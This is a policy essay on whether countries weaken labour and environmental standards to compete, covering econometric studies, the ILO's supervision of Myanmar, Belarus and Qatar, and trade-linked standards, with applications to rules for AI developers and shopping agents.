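Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, just before the law took effect, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding measures attached to them. She sees it as an effort to promise as little as possible in law. But any company would have a reason to do the same, because a developer that puts a detailed promise into its legal framework can be penalized for breaking it, while a rival that leaves the promise out avoids that risk. A law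 that enforces whatever companies choose to promise therefore discourages ambitious promises, unless it also sets a minimum for what companies must promise.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that cared only about the fine would not delay a major release by even a day to avoid it.

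## Do countries cut labour and environmental standards to compete?

Governments may also worry that if a rule makes firms lose business, the firms could move to a country with a weaker one. They have worried about this with factories for much longer than with AI, and economists have tested it with data from more than a hundred countries. In the usual account of a race to the bottom, businesses shift investment or trade toward countries with lower standards, and governments lower their own standards because others have lowered theirs.

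A company may build a factory in a country whose rules have always been lax, without any government having cut its standards. Governments may also cut standards to attract investors who pay no attention to them. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards*, point out that a race could start merely because politicians mistakenly believe that lower standards attract investment. Saleska and Engel suspected American states of making this mistake.

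### Testing whether governments respond to one another

Economists usually test this with a spatial regression, a statistical method that estimates how far a country's standard moves with the standards of its rivals. In simplified form,

country's standard = *b* × (weighted average of rivals' standards) + effects of the country's own circumstances.

Those circumstances include the country's wealth, its growth and the politics of its government. If *b* is 0.5, the country lowers its standard by half a point when its rivals' average falls by one point. If *b* is zero, the country ignores its rivals' standards.

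The researcher chooses the weights based on which rivals they think matter. Suppose a country has three rivals with economies of size 60, 30 and 10, and the researcher weights them by size. If the largest rival cuts its standard by 10 points, the weighted average falls by 6 points, and with a *b* of 0.5 the country cuts its own standard by 3 points. If the smallest rival makes the same cut, the country cuts its standard by only half a point. Other researchers weight rivals by distance or by how similar their exports are. Poorly chosen weights can hide real competition or suggest competition between countries that are not rivals.

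The size of *b* also determines how far a race would go. If two countries each match half of the other's cuts, and A lowers its standard by 1 point for domestic reasons, B follows with 0.5, A responds with a further 0.25, and so on. The cuts keep shrinking and total about 1.33 points for A and 0.67 for B. Standards fall further than A intended, but they level off. If *b* is 1 or more, the cuts never shrink.

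A positive *b* can arise without competition. A recession may lead many governments to relax their rules at the same time. A government may also copy a neighbour's reform because it seemed to work, or because voters compare the two countries. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, investigated whether exporting countries adopt the labour standards of the countries they sell to, as the California effect would predict. Imitation can lower standards as well as raise them, so a general decline does not prove that governments were competing.

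Another problem is that countries can influence each other. If France responds to Germany while Germany responds to France, a simple regression cannot separate the two effects. Researchers therefore look for an instrument, something that changes the rival's standard without directly affecting the country they are studying. For example, a left-wing victory in a German election may lead to stricter German labour law. If French law then becomes stricter, and the election did not affect France in any other way, researchers can attribute the French change to the German one. But they still cannot tell from the instrument whether France was competing with Germany or copying it.

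Shocks that affect every country are hard to remove from a spatial regression. The normal method is to compare countries only with others in the same year, but in a spatial regression this will produce a negative *b* even if no government has reacted to another. Suppose three countries have standards of 10, 20 and 30. The average of the other two is 25 for the first country, 20 for the second and 15 for the third. The strictest country has the lowest average among its rivals only because its own standard is left out. When Davies and Vadlamannati used this method, their main estimate was −5.8. Researchers running spatial regressions usually control for a long-term trend or for five-year periods instead, which can leave shorter shocks in the data.

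### Competition for investment

In *A race to the bottom in labor standards*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) used data on 135 countries over 17 years and found that a country's labour standards tend to fall when standards elsewhere fall. The relationship is clearer in enforcement than in law, and it is strongest among developing countries that already have weak standards.

The 2011 working paper describes the measure, an index covering 37 kinds of violation of workers' rights to organise, bargain collectively and strike. Some violations are in the law itself, such as limits on the right to strike, and others occur in practice. The two are only weakly correlated, so a country can have good labour laws and still tolerate many violations in practice.

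The working paper covers a different sample, of 148 countries from 1985 to 2002, so its figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. If every other country lowered its standard by one point, a country would lower its own by 0.41 points. A fall of one standard deviation elsewhere would reduce a country's overall score by 3.8% and its score for practices by 3%. Davies and Vadlamannati found no clear effect on laws using their main weights, which reflect the size of each rival's economy. The fall in the practices score was 4.3% among countries with standards below the median and 0.8% among those above it.

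A government could produce this pattern deliberately, by passing laws to satisfy foreign critics and ignoring violations to please investors, or unintentionally, because it lacked inspectors. The index also depends on reported violations, so a country's score can worsen when workers become more willing to complain. Davies and Vadlamannati think increased complaints are an unlikely explanation because laws were getting worse over the same period. That is a fair reply, but it does not establish that countries were competing, because governments copying one another's deregulation would also have weakened both law and practice. The study also did not test whether investors rewarded the cuts.

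Olney's *A Race to the Bottom* (2013) tested both parts of the race using data from 26 OECD countries from 1985 to 2007. It looked at employment protection, the rules on firing workers and hiring temporary ones, which the OECD scores from 0 to 6. The average score fell from 2.45 to 2.04 over the period. Hoover caused alarm in Europe in a well-known case in 1993, when it moved a vacuum cleaner plant from Dijon to Scotland and an executive named France's higher non-wage labour costs as one of the reasons.

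Olney measured investment by the sales of American companies' foreign subsidiaries. In his basic estimates, a 1% reduction in employment protection went with a 0.2% rise in those sales. The rise was 0.8% for goods that the subsidiaries sent back to the United States. Companies making goods for export back home can choose among many countries, while those selling to local customers have more reason to stay near them. Labour-intensive industries also responded strongly, but industries such as food and chemicals did not. Methods designed to isolate cause and effect raised the estimate for total sales to about 0.5%.

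This is good evidence that businesses respond to labour rules, because the effect is largest where it should be in theory. Olney's evidence on governments is weaker. In his basic estimates, a 1% cut by rivals led a country to cut its own protection by between 1.1% and 1.8%, depending on the weights. When he used instrumental variables, the range was 1.6% to 2.9%. If countries respond to each cut with a larger one, the cuts should keep growing. At 1.8%, a 1% cut would lead to a cut of more than 10% after four rounds. Yet average protection fell by only 17% in 22 years, and some countries, including France, made their rules stricter.

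A shared movement toward flexible labour markets may explain part of these estimates. Olney argues against this because his instruments should remove such a trend, and using them made the estimates larger. But the instruments rely on party politics and union membership in rival countries, which can also move together across rich countries. His data cover laws but not enforcement, so they cannot show whether governments cut standards further by inspecting less.

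### Competition for export markets

Countries also compete to sell goods abroad, and studies of that competition have reached different conclusions. *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) examined whether a country treats unions worse after its export rivals start to do so. It used two datasets on union rights in practice, one covering 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other covering 144 countries from 1994 to 2010.

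Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi put much of their work into identifying which countries compete with each other. An earlier study by Zhiyuan Wang had found a race to the bottom after sorting exports into ten broad categories, one of which contains both cork products and steel. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used narrower categories. They also gave more weight to countries that export more of a product, since Cambodia has more reason to watch China than the reverse. Finally, they let total exposure to competition vary by country, because a country that exports little has less to fear from rivals.

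They also looked only at years in which the rivals' treatment of unions had worsened on balance. The race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that countries will follow cuts, but does not predict how they will react to improvements. Including years of improvement could make countries that improve together look like countries that compete by cutting.

The estimated effect was close to zero in the earlier data and slightly negative in the later data, and neither estimate was statistically significant. The result held for low- and middle-income countries alone, and also when democracies were excluded. The main exception was one weakly significant estimate based on broad product categories.

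Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also looked for "regulatory chill", in which competition discourages governments from raising standards without making them cut any. If governments were holding back for fear of their rivals, they should raise standards once their rivals had done so. They found no sign of this in the data. The possibility matters for a new technology because a government with few rules has little to cut but may still decide not to write more.

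These results cover only export competition and union rights. Countries might still compete by allowing longer hours or less safe factories, or they might weaken standards to protect their own firms from imports.

### Whether more foreign investment weakens labour rights

Im and McLaren (2021), in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights*, ask whether labour rights weaken as foreign investment becomes more available. They argue that this is the question critics of globalisation ask, and that studies of competition for investment do not quite answer it, because governments may respond to one another whether or not globalisation is increasing.

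They used data on 149 countries from 1985 to 2002, when investment was rising and labour rights were generally weakening. But rights did not weaken more in the countries where investment rose most. Their method does not use an average of rivals' standards, so they could remove the effect of shocks that hit all countries in the same year without creating the false negative result described above.

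A simple comparison may still mislead, because a new pro-business government might restrict unions and cut corporate taxes at the same time. Investment attracted by the tax cut would then seem to result from the weaker unions. To avoid this, Im and McLaren predicted each country's foreign investment from how much its usual investors were investing elsewhere. If Japanese firms supply most of a country's foreign investment and start investing more in the rest of the world, the country can expect more too, whatever its own government does.

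For the average effect, this prediction was very weak. The first-stage F statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, was 0.16, and researchers usually want it to be at least 10. The resulting estimate is consistent with a large effect in either direction, so the finding of no average effect depends on the simple comparison.

When Im and McLaren allowed the effect to vary with the distance to a country's rivals, the instrument was much stronger, with an F statistic of about 20. More investment was then associated with stronger labour rights where rivals were nearby and weaker rights where they were far away, which surprised them. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, a related theoretical paper, predicts that additional rivals do more damage when they are similar to the country, as neighbours often are. When Im and McLaren measured similarity by industry instead of distance, the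 instrument was weak again and the result was unclear.

### Why the labour studies disagree

| Study | Countries and period | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Vadlamannati | 135 countries, 17 years | Union rights in law and in practice | Countries follow one another down, more in practice than in law |
| Olney | 26 OECD countries, 1985–2007 | Laws on hiring and firing | Investment rises when protection falls, and countries follow one another |
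| Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi | 137 countries, 1985–2002; 144 countries, 1994–2010 | Union rights in practice | Countries do not follow export rivals down |
| Im and McLaren | 149 countries, 1985–2002 | Union rights in law and in practice | More investment has no clear average effect |

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi think the way earlier researchers defined rivals and combined cuts with improvements led them to conclude too quickly that they had found a race. These criticisms are reasonable, but when Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi relaxed their own choices one at a time, they still found almost no sign of a race. So their more careful method is unlikely to fully explain why their results differ from earlier ones.

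The kind of competition probably matters more. A government that wants a new factory may be negotiating with one company that can name its demands. An exporter's costs depend on wages, exchange rates and productivity as well as union rights, so weakening those rights may do little for its sales. But an older study of 90 developing countries, Mosley and Uno's *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top* (2007), found nearly the opposite pattern, in which foreign investment went with stronger labour rights and trade competition with weaker ones. Mosley and Uno did not correct for the possibility that labour rights affect investment, so their result on investment is less reliable than the later ones.

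Im and McLaren's result is compatible with those of Davies and Vadlamannati. In the example of countries A and B, each matches half of the other's cuts, but one of them has to cut first. That first cut may happen for reasons unrelated to foreign investment, such as an election or a recession. Competition would then make the decline larger without having started it.

Together, the studies give moderate support to the idea that countries competing for investment lower their standards when their competitors do, especially where standards are already weak. They give little support to the idea that countries competing for exports do the same. An estimate like 0.41 implies that standards would fall somewhat but settle well above zero.

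### Polluting industries and where they go

Economists studying environmental standards have mostly looked at whether businesses respond to rules. The pollution haven hypothesis is that freer trade will cause polluting industries to gather in countries with weak environmental rules. The pollution haven effect is a more modest claim, that stricter rules make a country's polluting industries less competitive. The effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false. For example, a steel company may expand abroad a little because of a new rule at home, but keep most of its mills in a rich country with strict rules because the skilled workers, capital and customers it needs are there.

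Morgan (2009) cites several studies from the late 1980s and 1990s, including work by Adam Jaffe and colleagues in 1995, as suggesting that environmental rules had at most a negligible effect on where polluting firms opened new plants. These results made the fear of a race to the bottom look exaggerated. Morgan adds that later studies of the US Clean Air Act typically found that stricter standards deterred new polluting plants.

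One reason for the change is that governments don't adopt strict rules at random. Suppose a region has a deep harbour that oil refineries need. Its government can regulate the refineries strictly because they have nowhere better to go. A researcher who compares regions will find many refineries where rules are strict, and may conclude that the rules do no harm to business even if they drove some refineries away. Millimet and Roy (2016), in *Empirical Tests of the Pollution Haven Hypothesis When Environmental Regulation Is Endogenous*, found that correcting for this kind of problem makes a difference large enough to matter economically.

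Combining different products into one industry can also hide the effect. Suppose half of an industry makes a dirty product and half makes a clean one. A stricter rule drives the dirty half abroad, and the average cost of pollution control among the remaining firms falls. In the data, imports rise while that average cost falls, even though the rule caused the rise in imports.

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, modelled these sources of error and tried to correct for them. They studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries where the cost of controlling pollution had risen most. In an earlier version of the paper, Levinson and Taylor (2004) estimated that, for the 20 industries regulation hit hardest, the change in net imports due to regulation equalled more than half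 of the total growth in those industries' trade.

*Pollution Havens* (2022) reports that four studies of American trade, including Levinson and Taylor's, all find that stricter rules increase net imports. That finding covers only one large, rich country and doesn't show whether other governments weakened their rules to win the business.

### Cost and mobility

Averages across industries hide large differences in how environmental standards affect trade. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2003) found that pollution control is a small part of total costs for most industries and has no relationship to their trade. The industries with the highest pollution-control costs also tend to be the least able to move. After accounting for these differences, the paper found that pollution-control costs had a significant effect on trade in polluting industries that could move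 easily, and on imports from developing countries.

Both cost and mobility matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose three factories each have yearly costs of 100. Moving abroad would eliminate all their pollution-control costs but add yearly costs for transport and new buildings.

| Factory | Yearly cost of pollution control | Extra yearly cost of moving | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
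| Clothing | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Cement | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Electronic parts | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Only the electronics factory moves. A researcher who studied only the clothing factory would conclude that environmental rules cost too little to matter, while studying only the cement factory, the most heavily regulated, would suggest that even expensive rules have no effect. A government worried about losing business needs to know how many of its firms resemble the electronics factory.

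### American states that follow one another

Studies of environmental rules also test whether governments respond to one another, often using American states. Davies and Vadlamannati list work by Fredriksson and Millimet, among others, and say that such studies tend to find results consistent with a race to the bottom. These results don't prove that states are competing, because states that imitate one another would also change their rules at similar times.

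Whether states react to laxer or stricter rivals helps to separate competition from imitation. A state that competes for factories should react when a rival becomes laxer than itself, since it could then lose business, but has much less reason to react when a rival becomes stricter. A state that imitates its neighbours might follow them in either direction. The lopsided responses that Konisky and Woods found in 35 years of state enforcement are therefore better evidence of competition than a simple positive *b*. In Engel's survey, by contrast, regulators reported reacting to stricter states almost as often as to laxer ones. But her survey asked about the standards themselves, and a state can carry out fewer inspections without changing its standards.

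### From factories to AI agents

Nobody can yet run a comparable study of AI agents, because there are too few rules and years of data. But the factory studies suggest which agent rules governments are most likely to weaken.

Most environmental rules cost too little to make a factory move, and a confirmation step costs an agent vendor almost nothing to run. But a study that counted only spending on staff and equipment would underestimate the cost of a rule for agents, because it would leave out the sales lost to prompts and delays.

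Governments have more reason to weaken a rule to compete when vendors can escape it by moving. A vendor that leaves France must still follow French rules on the agents it sells there. Similarly, Olney found that subsidiaries selling to local customers respond least to labour rules. France might still weaken such a rule because French shoppers or vendors dislike it, but it would not need to do so to keep the vendor's jobs.

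Rules on training are easier to escape, though this depends on where a company can get computing power. A company that needs a new data centre may have to wait years for construction and a power connection before it can move. One that already rents capacity in several countries could move its next training run much sooner. Governments are therefore more likely to compete by loosening training rules as suitable data centres spread. Staff, security and export controls on chips may still keep much of the work where it is.

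The labour studies also suggest that a government under pressure may keep its law but enforce it less. Suppose the two shopping-agent vendors, which each gain 10 by dropping the confirmation step, face a fine of 50 and a regulator that catches one violation in four. The expected penalty is 12.5, so both vendors keep the step. If the government leaves the law unchanged but cuts the regulator's staff until it catches one violation in ten, the expected penalty falls to 5 and both vendors drop the step.

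Comparing countries' AI laws would show no change in this case. Counting fines could also mislead, because fines might fall when vendors obey the rule or when nobody is looking for violations. Researchers could learn more by buying the same item through a random sample of agents each year and recording how many ask for approval before they pay.

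## Can supervision and publicity hold a minimum? The record of the ILO

A government can keep its labour law and quietly stop enforcing it. Other governments are more likely to keep enforcing theirs if somebody they trust can tell them who is complying. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has tried to provide that information since 1919. Its founders gave competition as one reason for creating it. In the preamble to its constitution, they called a nation's failure to adopt humane working conditions "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve theirs.

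Countries are in much the same position as the two vendors, so they need reliable monitoring and enforcement to cooperate, as Menashe explains in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters* (2026). The ILO monitors a great deal, but it cannot fine a state or bar its goods from a market.

### Which rules bind which states

Each of the ILO's 187 member states sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to vote on standards at the annual Conference. Adopting a convention requires a two-thirds majority, and the convention binds only the states that ratify it. In June 2026 the Conference adopted a convention on work arranged through digital platforms. The global union federation IndustriALL called it a breakthrough, but it too binds only the states that ratify it.

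The core principles are an exception, because the ILO's 1998 declaration requires every member to respect the right to organise and the other fundamental rights, whether or not it has ratified the conventions on them. The United States and China, for example, have not ratified the two main conventions on unions, No. 87 on freedom of association and No. 98 on collective bargaining. Both must still respect the principle behind these conventions, but the principle is much less detailed than the conventions themselves.

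### From a questionnaire to Article 33

The ILO's supervision starts with routine paperwork and becomes more serious if a government does not respond.

| Stage | What starts it | States covered | What the ILO can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | A schedule: every three years for fundamental conventions, every six for others | Those that have ratified the convention | Ask the government what it has done in law and in practice |
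| Committee of Experts | The government's report | The same | Request more information or publish a critical observation |
| Conference committee | The experts' report | A short list of the same states | Question the government in public and adopt conclusions |
| Committee on Freedom of Association | A complaint from a union, an employers' body or another government | Every member | Investigate, recommend remedies and follow up |
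| Commission of Inquiry | A complaint from another ratifying state, a Conference delegate or the ILO's Governing Body | Those that have ratified the convention | Investigate in depth and make recommendations |
| Article 33 | Failure to carry out those recommendations | The same | Recommend action by other members |

The 20 jurists on the Committee of Experts depend heavily on what governments tell them. Unions and employers may comment, but Ma (2025) points out in *International Monitoring and Labor Rights* that a government can choose which national associations to consult and on which issues.

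The Committee on Freedom of Association, created in 1951, avoids this problem because unions can complain to it directly. It has received more than 3,000 complaints and closed fewer than 5% for lack of evidence. In one recent case about the arrest of labour activists in China, the government said the arrests were unrelated to labour protests. The committee asked for the court documents and obtained some of them.

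Most governments that the experts criticise in writing never have to answer publicly before the Conference committee. In 2026 the committee discussed cases from 23 member states and held special sessions on Belarus and Myanmar, according to the Turkish Ministry of Labour and Social Security.

Article 33 is the last resort. It lets the Governing Body recommend that the Conference take "such action as it may deem wise and expedient to secure compliance". Governments hold half the seats on the Governing Body, and employers and workers hold a quarter each. The original constitution mentioned economic measures, but the members removed that wording in 1946. The Conference can still urge states to cut trade, but each state decides whether to do so. The ILO has used Article 33 three times.

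### Myanmar in 2000

A Commission of Inquiry reported in 1998 that forced labour was widespread in Myanmar, then under military rule. Soldiers made villagers carry supplies, build camps and work in the fields. In June 2000 the Conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their relations with Myanmar and make sure these did not help the regime use forced labour. The measures were to take effect that November.

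Under this threat, the junta made forced labour a crime in October, a month before the deadline. UN News' *UN agency calls for greater efforts to end forced labour in Myanmar* (2001) reported that an ILO mission a year later found the ban had had limited effect, especially where the army was present.

Other countries and foreign companies responded unevenly. The European Union had already withdrawn Myanmar's tariff preferences in 1997. The United States banned imports from Myanmar in 2003, after an attack on the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. The law referred to the ILO in setting out what the junta would have to change. The underwear maker Triumph and British American Tobacco left under pressure from campaigners, but the French oil company Total stayed and Thailand went on buying Myanmar's gas.

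The ILO did gain a presence in the country through a March 2002 understanding with the junta, published by VOA, to appoint a liaison officer. From 2007, victims of forced labour could complain through the ILO's office, which helped free some child soldiers. The ILO lifted its restrictions in 2012 and 2013, after a partly civilian government had begun wider reforms. Western sanctions and the generals' wish to depend less on China probably contributed to those reforms, so it is uncertain how much the ILO contributed.

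### Belarus in 2023

Belarus ignored the ILO for much longer. A Commission of Inquiry found in 2004 that the government was interfering with independent unions and recommended changes. The government went further after the mass protests of 2020, and in 2022 it jailed union leaders and dissolved their organisations. On 12 June 2023 the Conference invoked Article 33 by 301 votes to 54, with 108 abstentions, according to *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* (2023) from the Belarusian union outlet Salidarnast.

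The ILO followed up with an action plan in March 2024 and a round table that May. It also appointed a special envoy, Lelio Bentes Corrêa, but Belarus refuses to recognise his mandate. Western governments could add little economic pressure because they had already imposed heavy sanctions over the repression of 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine. Russia, Belarus's main trading partner, opposed the ILO's action.

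In late 2025 Belarus released two union leaders, Aliaksandr Yarashuk and Hennadz Fiadynich, but seized their passports and withheld their pensions, according to Salidarnast's *Now authorities accuse ILO itself* (2025). Belarus was freeing political prisoners around that time in talks over American sanctions, so the ILO's demands may not have been the main reason for the two men's release.

Yarashuk said that in March 2026 the government still held 20 members of independent unions and had not reversed the dissolution of their federation. That month, nearly three years after the ILO invoked Article 33, the Governing Body voted 40 to 2 to repeat its demands, including that independent doctors be allowed to visit the prisoners, and asked for a reply by the end of October (Salidarnast's *The ILO Governing Body calls on Belarus to cooperate*).

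### Myanmar again in 2025

Myanmar's army seized power again in February 2021 and imprisoned trade unionists or drove them into hiding. In 2023 a second Commission of Inquiry called for their release and for an end to the army's use of forced and child labour. The junta did not comply, and on 5 June 2025 the Conference invoked Article 33. It acted by consensus, although China, Russia, Belarus and Laos objected, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025).

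Myanmar's labour ministry called the decision politically motivated and said it would not affect any business, according to Eleven Media's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025). Elsewhere, however, the junta warned that the country could lose investment, export privileges and jobs because of the decision. Eleven Media counted only one earlier use of Article 33, in 2000, and overlooked Belarus.

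A year later, Myanmar still had its most valuable export privilege. After the Conference's special sitting on Myanmar that June, IndustriALL (2026) reported that the EU, which takes 54% of the country's clothing exports, had kept its tariff preferences in place. Western brands were still buying from factories whose workers earned less than $100 a month. The army also kept receiving jet fuel for its air attacks, according to *New Report* by APHEDA, the Australian unions' aid agency.

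The EU's position looks inconsistent because it supports the Article 33 resolution and regularly condemns the junta. But clothing factories employ roughly half a million people in Myanmar, many of them women. The US-ASEAN Business Council found that this divided unions over broad sanctions. IndustriALL wants the preferences to end and brands to leave responsibly, partly because the junta makes exporters convert their foreign currency on its terms.

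The junta released three prominent unionists in October 2025 and nine other labour activists the following February. The EU welcomed the releases but saw no other real progress (European Union, *ILO Governing Body, 356th session*, 2026). In June 2026 the EU was still reporting forced labour, particularly through conscription, and asking the junta to guarantee that an ILO mission could visit safely (European Union, *ILC114*, 2026). Meanwhile, the ILO was building a confidential system for recording violations.

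Exclusion from ILO meetings seems to bother Myanmar's rulers. In September 2026 the military-appointed government sought help from other South-East Asian states to get back in, according to Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026). But it did not stop demanding money from workers. In November, *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta’s tax and remittance demands* (Aung Naing, 2026) reported a new union complaint about a rule that migrants must send a quarter of their wages home. The ILO plans to discuss the complaint in February 2027.

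### Does ratification change what employers do?

Article 33 cases make the ILO look less effective than it is, because it invokes the article only after everything milder has failed. Statistical studies also include ordinary countries, but their results can mislead because governments choose whether to ratify. Suppose ten countries that already treat unions well ratify a convention and ten that treat them badly do not. The first ten will have better union rights afterwards even if ratification changed nothing.

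*Why do states commit to international labor standards?* (Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi, 2014) studied ratifications of ILO conventions from 1948 to 2009. According to Ma's summary, it found that governments are more willing to ratify once their economic partners have done so, because they then worry less about losing investment and exports. This is encouraging for common standards, but it also means that late ratifiers may only be keeping up appearances, while early ones may already be planning reforms.

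Peksen and Blanton (2017), in *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights*, found that ratifying seven fundamental conventions was associated with less respect for workers' rights between 1981 and 2011. Early ratification by states already willing to comply cannot explain this, since it would make ratification look better than it is. Some governments may ratify to gain respectability and then neglect the rules. Others may ratify to calm their critics when conditions are already deteriorating. Ratification may also draw attention to previously unrecorded abuses.

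By contrast, *Compliance without coercion* (Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg, 2021) found that the ILO's published criticism reduced severe violations. Ma argues that such results conflict partly because researchers have combined changes in law with changes in practice and overlooked where the ILO gets its information.

To separate these, Ma used records for 177 states from 1985 to 2012 and an index of 37 kinds of union rights violations, like the index Davies and Vadlamannati used. Ratifying both main conventions on unions puts a state under the supervision of the Committee of Experts. Ma compared 23 states that ratified both during the period with states that had not, matching them on income, trade, investment, democracy and past treatment of unions. The ratifying states' laws improved for the first few years, but their practices did not detectably change.

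Complaints to the Committee on Freedom of Association had a broader effect. Both law and practice tended to improve in the year after a new report on a complaint. Ma attributes this to unions, which supply details of what happens in workplaces and so let the ILO press a government about particular arrests or dismissals. Experts who depend on the government's own account are mostly limited to checking the text of its laws.

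Practice improved modestly, by about 0.11 points per report. The average country faced about six complaints over the 28 years, each lasting two or three years. At roughly one report a year, that makes 12 to 18 reports and a total gain of about 1.4 to 2 points. For comparison, a general ban on unions has a weight of 10 in the index, and a rule requiring official permission to join one has a weight of 1.

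Even this may overstate the ILO's influence. Unions tend to complain after an unusually bad year, and the next year might have been better without any report. The index also uses ILO reports as a source, so a change in what the ILO writes can change a country's score. Matching can't account for a government's private intention to reform. The evidence that supervision improves law is reasonably good, but the evidence that it improves practice is weaker and depends on letting workers speak for themselves.

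The ILO is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but its routine supervision appears to have the least effect on labour practices, where competition may do the most damage. Davies and Vadlamannati found that countries follow one another in lowering labour standards more in practice than in law.

### Qatar before the World Cup

Qatar changed much more than Myanmar or Belarus, although the ILO never sent it a Commission of Inquiry. In 2010 it was chosen to host the 2022 football World Cup, and it relied on migrants to build the stadiums, roads and hotels. Under its *kafala* (sponsorship) system, migrant workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. In June 2014 workers' delegates to the ILO Conference filed a complaint alleging that Qatar was breaking the conventions on forced labour and labour inspection.

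The Governing Body postponed its decision on a Commission of Inquiry several times. In 2017 Qatar and the ILO agreed on a reform programme, which Qatar paid for, and that November the Governing Body closed the complaint. The ILO opened an office in Doha the next year. Qatar abolished exit permits for most workers in 2018 and for most others, including domestic workers, in 2020. It also allowed workers to change jobs without their employer's permission, and in March 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, for workers of every nationality.

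Practice again lagged behind the law. Some employers kept obstructing workers who wanted to leave, and others paid late or not at all. Migrants still could not form unions, though some companies set up joint committees of workers and managers.

The complaint was one of several pressures that came before the reforms. Newspapers had reported the deaths of Nepali workers in 2013, and human rights groups and unions were pressing FIFA (football's governing body) and its sponsors. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states cut ties with Qatar and closed their borders to it, which gave Qatar a strong reason to seek goodwill elsewhere. Qatar reached its agreement with the ILO a few months later.

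Qatar might have made some of these changes without the ILO. Its neighbours Bahrain and Saudi Arabia made it easier for migrants to change jobs in 2009 and 2021, and neither had gone through a comparable ILO complaint. But Qatar's reforms went further than Saudi Arabia's, and they followed a programme that ILO staff helped to design and carry out. Most likely, the World Cup and the blockade made Qatar willing to reform, while the ILO influenced what it did and how soon. The threat of a Commission of Inquiry mattered because Qatar cared what foreign governments, sponsors and football fans thought.

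### Trusted findings without a penalty

The ILO's main strength is that many others accept its definitions and findings. Menashe shows that trade agreements, companies' codes of conduct and courts increasingly refer to ILO standards, even when these do not legally bind the company or state involved. Without a common reference, governments, companies and courts might each define forced labour to suit themselves. A trade agreement could then prohibit a practice that a company's code allowed, and an exporter could choose the buyer with the least strict definition.

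Trusted findings also make the compliance condition easier to meet, because better detection allows a smaller penalty. For the two vendors, catching nine violations in ten instead of one in five would cut the necessary penalty from 50 to just over 11. But detection doesn't help if nobody imposes a penalty. Myanmar's army still uses forced labour, even though hardly any government disputes that it does.

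Leaving the penalty to member states brings back the original problem. A country that stops buying Myanmar's clothes gives up a cheap supplier, and the factories may find buyers elsewhere. Each government therefore has a reason to condemn a violation but leave the punishment to others. The Maritime Labour Convention, an ILO treaty on seafarers' conditions, avoids much of this problem by letting officials in foreign ports detain ships.

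Publicity can work without a formal sanction when the people who see it can take their business elsewhere. *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* (2025) examined 5,330 assessments of factories in seven countries by Better Work, a programme that grew out of the ILO's monitoring of Cambodian clothing factories. Compliance improved on the standards for which the programme published results, and on some for which it did not. A clothing factory depends on foreign buyers who may read the results, whereas the Belarusian government depends mainly on Russia, which votes against the ILO's findings.

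An international body for AI agents could copy the parts of the ILO's system that work. It could define what counts as a user's approval and take complaints from merchants, users and researchers, so that it would not have to rely on reports from vendors and their governments. It could also check compliance with some rules by buying an agent, which would give it an advantage over the ILO. Checking rules on training or security would require access that a developer or its government could refuse, as Belarus refuses to deal with the ILO's envoy.

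It would also have to be much faster. The ILO invoked Article 33 against Belarus more than 18 years after the Commission of Inquiry made its recommendations, while AI developers replace their leading models every few months. Even a quick, accurate finding that a vendor had removed a safeguard would do the vendor little harm unless customers left or a regulator could fine it or take its agent off the market.

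## Does tying standards to market access make them hold?

Some governments have tried to create the penalty that the ILO lacks by making access to their markets depend on labour or environmental standards. An exporter that loses a low tariff, or cannot sell at all, may lose more than it saved by ignoring the standard. Whether this works depends on what triggers the penalty, who bears it and how soon.

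| Design | What triggers it | Who bears it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour clause in the US agreement with Central America | A state's repeated failure to enforce its labour laws, if this affects trade | The state | Nine years in the one case to reach a ruling, which brought no penalty |
| Labour clause in the EU agreement with South Korea | A state's failure to respect basic labour rights | Nobody, because the clause carries no sanction | About two years to a ruling |
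| US–Cambodia textile agreement | Progress across the clothing industry | All clothing exporters, who gain a larger quota | A decision each year |
| Rapid Response Labor Mechanism | Denial of union rights at one workplace | That workplace and its customers | Weeks for the first measures |
| Import ban on goods made with forced labour | Forced labour at any stage of production | The importer and producer | At the border |
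| EU carbon border charge | Emissions from making the product | The importer | The year after import |

### Guatemala and South Korea

Under a 2004 agreement with the United States, Guatemala and its neighbours promised to enforce their own labour laws. In April 2008 the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, and six Guatemalan workers' organisations complained that Guatemala was breaking the promise. The US government eventually took the case to an arbitration panel, which ruled in June 2017.

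The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) recounts that the panel found Guatemala had failed to enforce some laws, but not "in a manner affecting trade". The United States had to prove both that the failure was sustained or recurring and that it affected trade. It showed that Guatemala had not made employers obey court orders at eight workplaces, in cases involving 74 workers. But the panel also required proof that each failure had given an employer a competitive advantage. It found such an advantage at only one company, which was not enough to establish a recurring failure.

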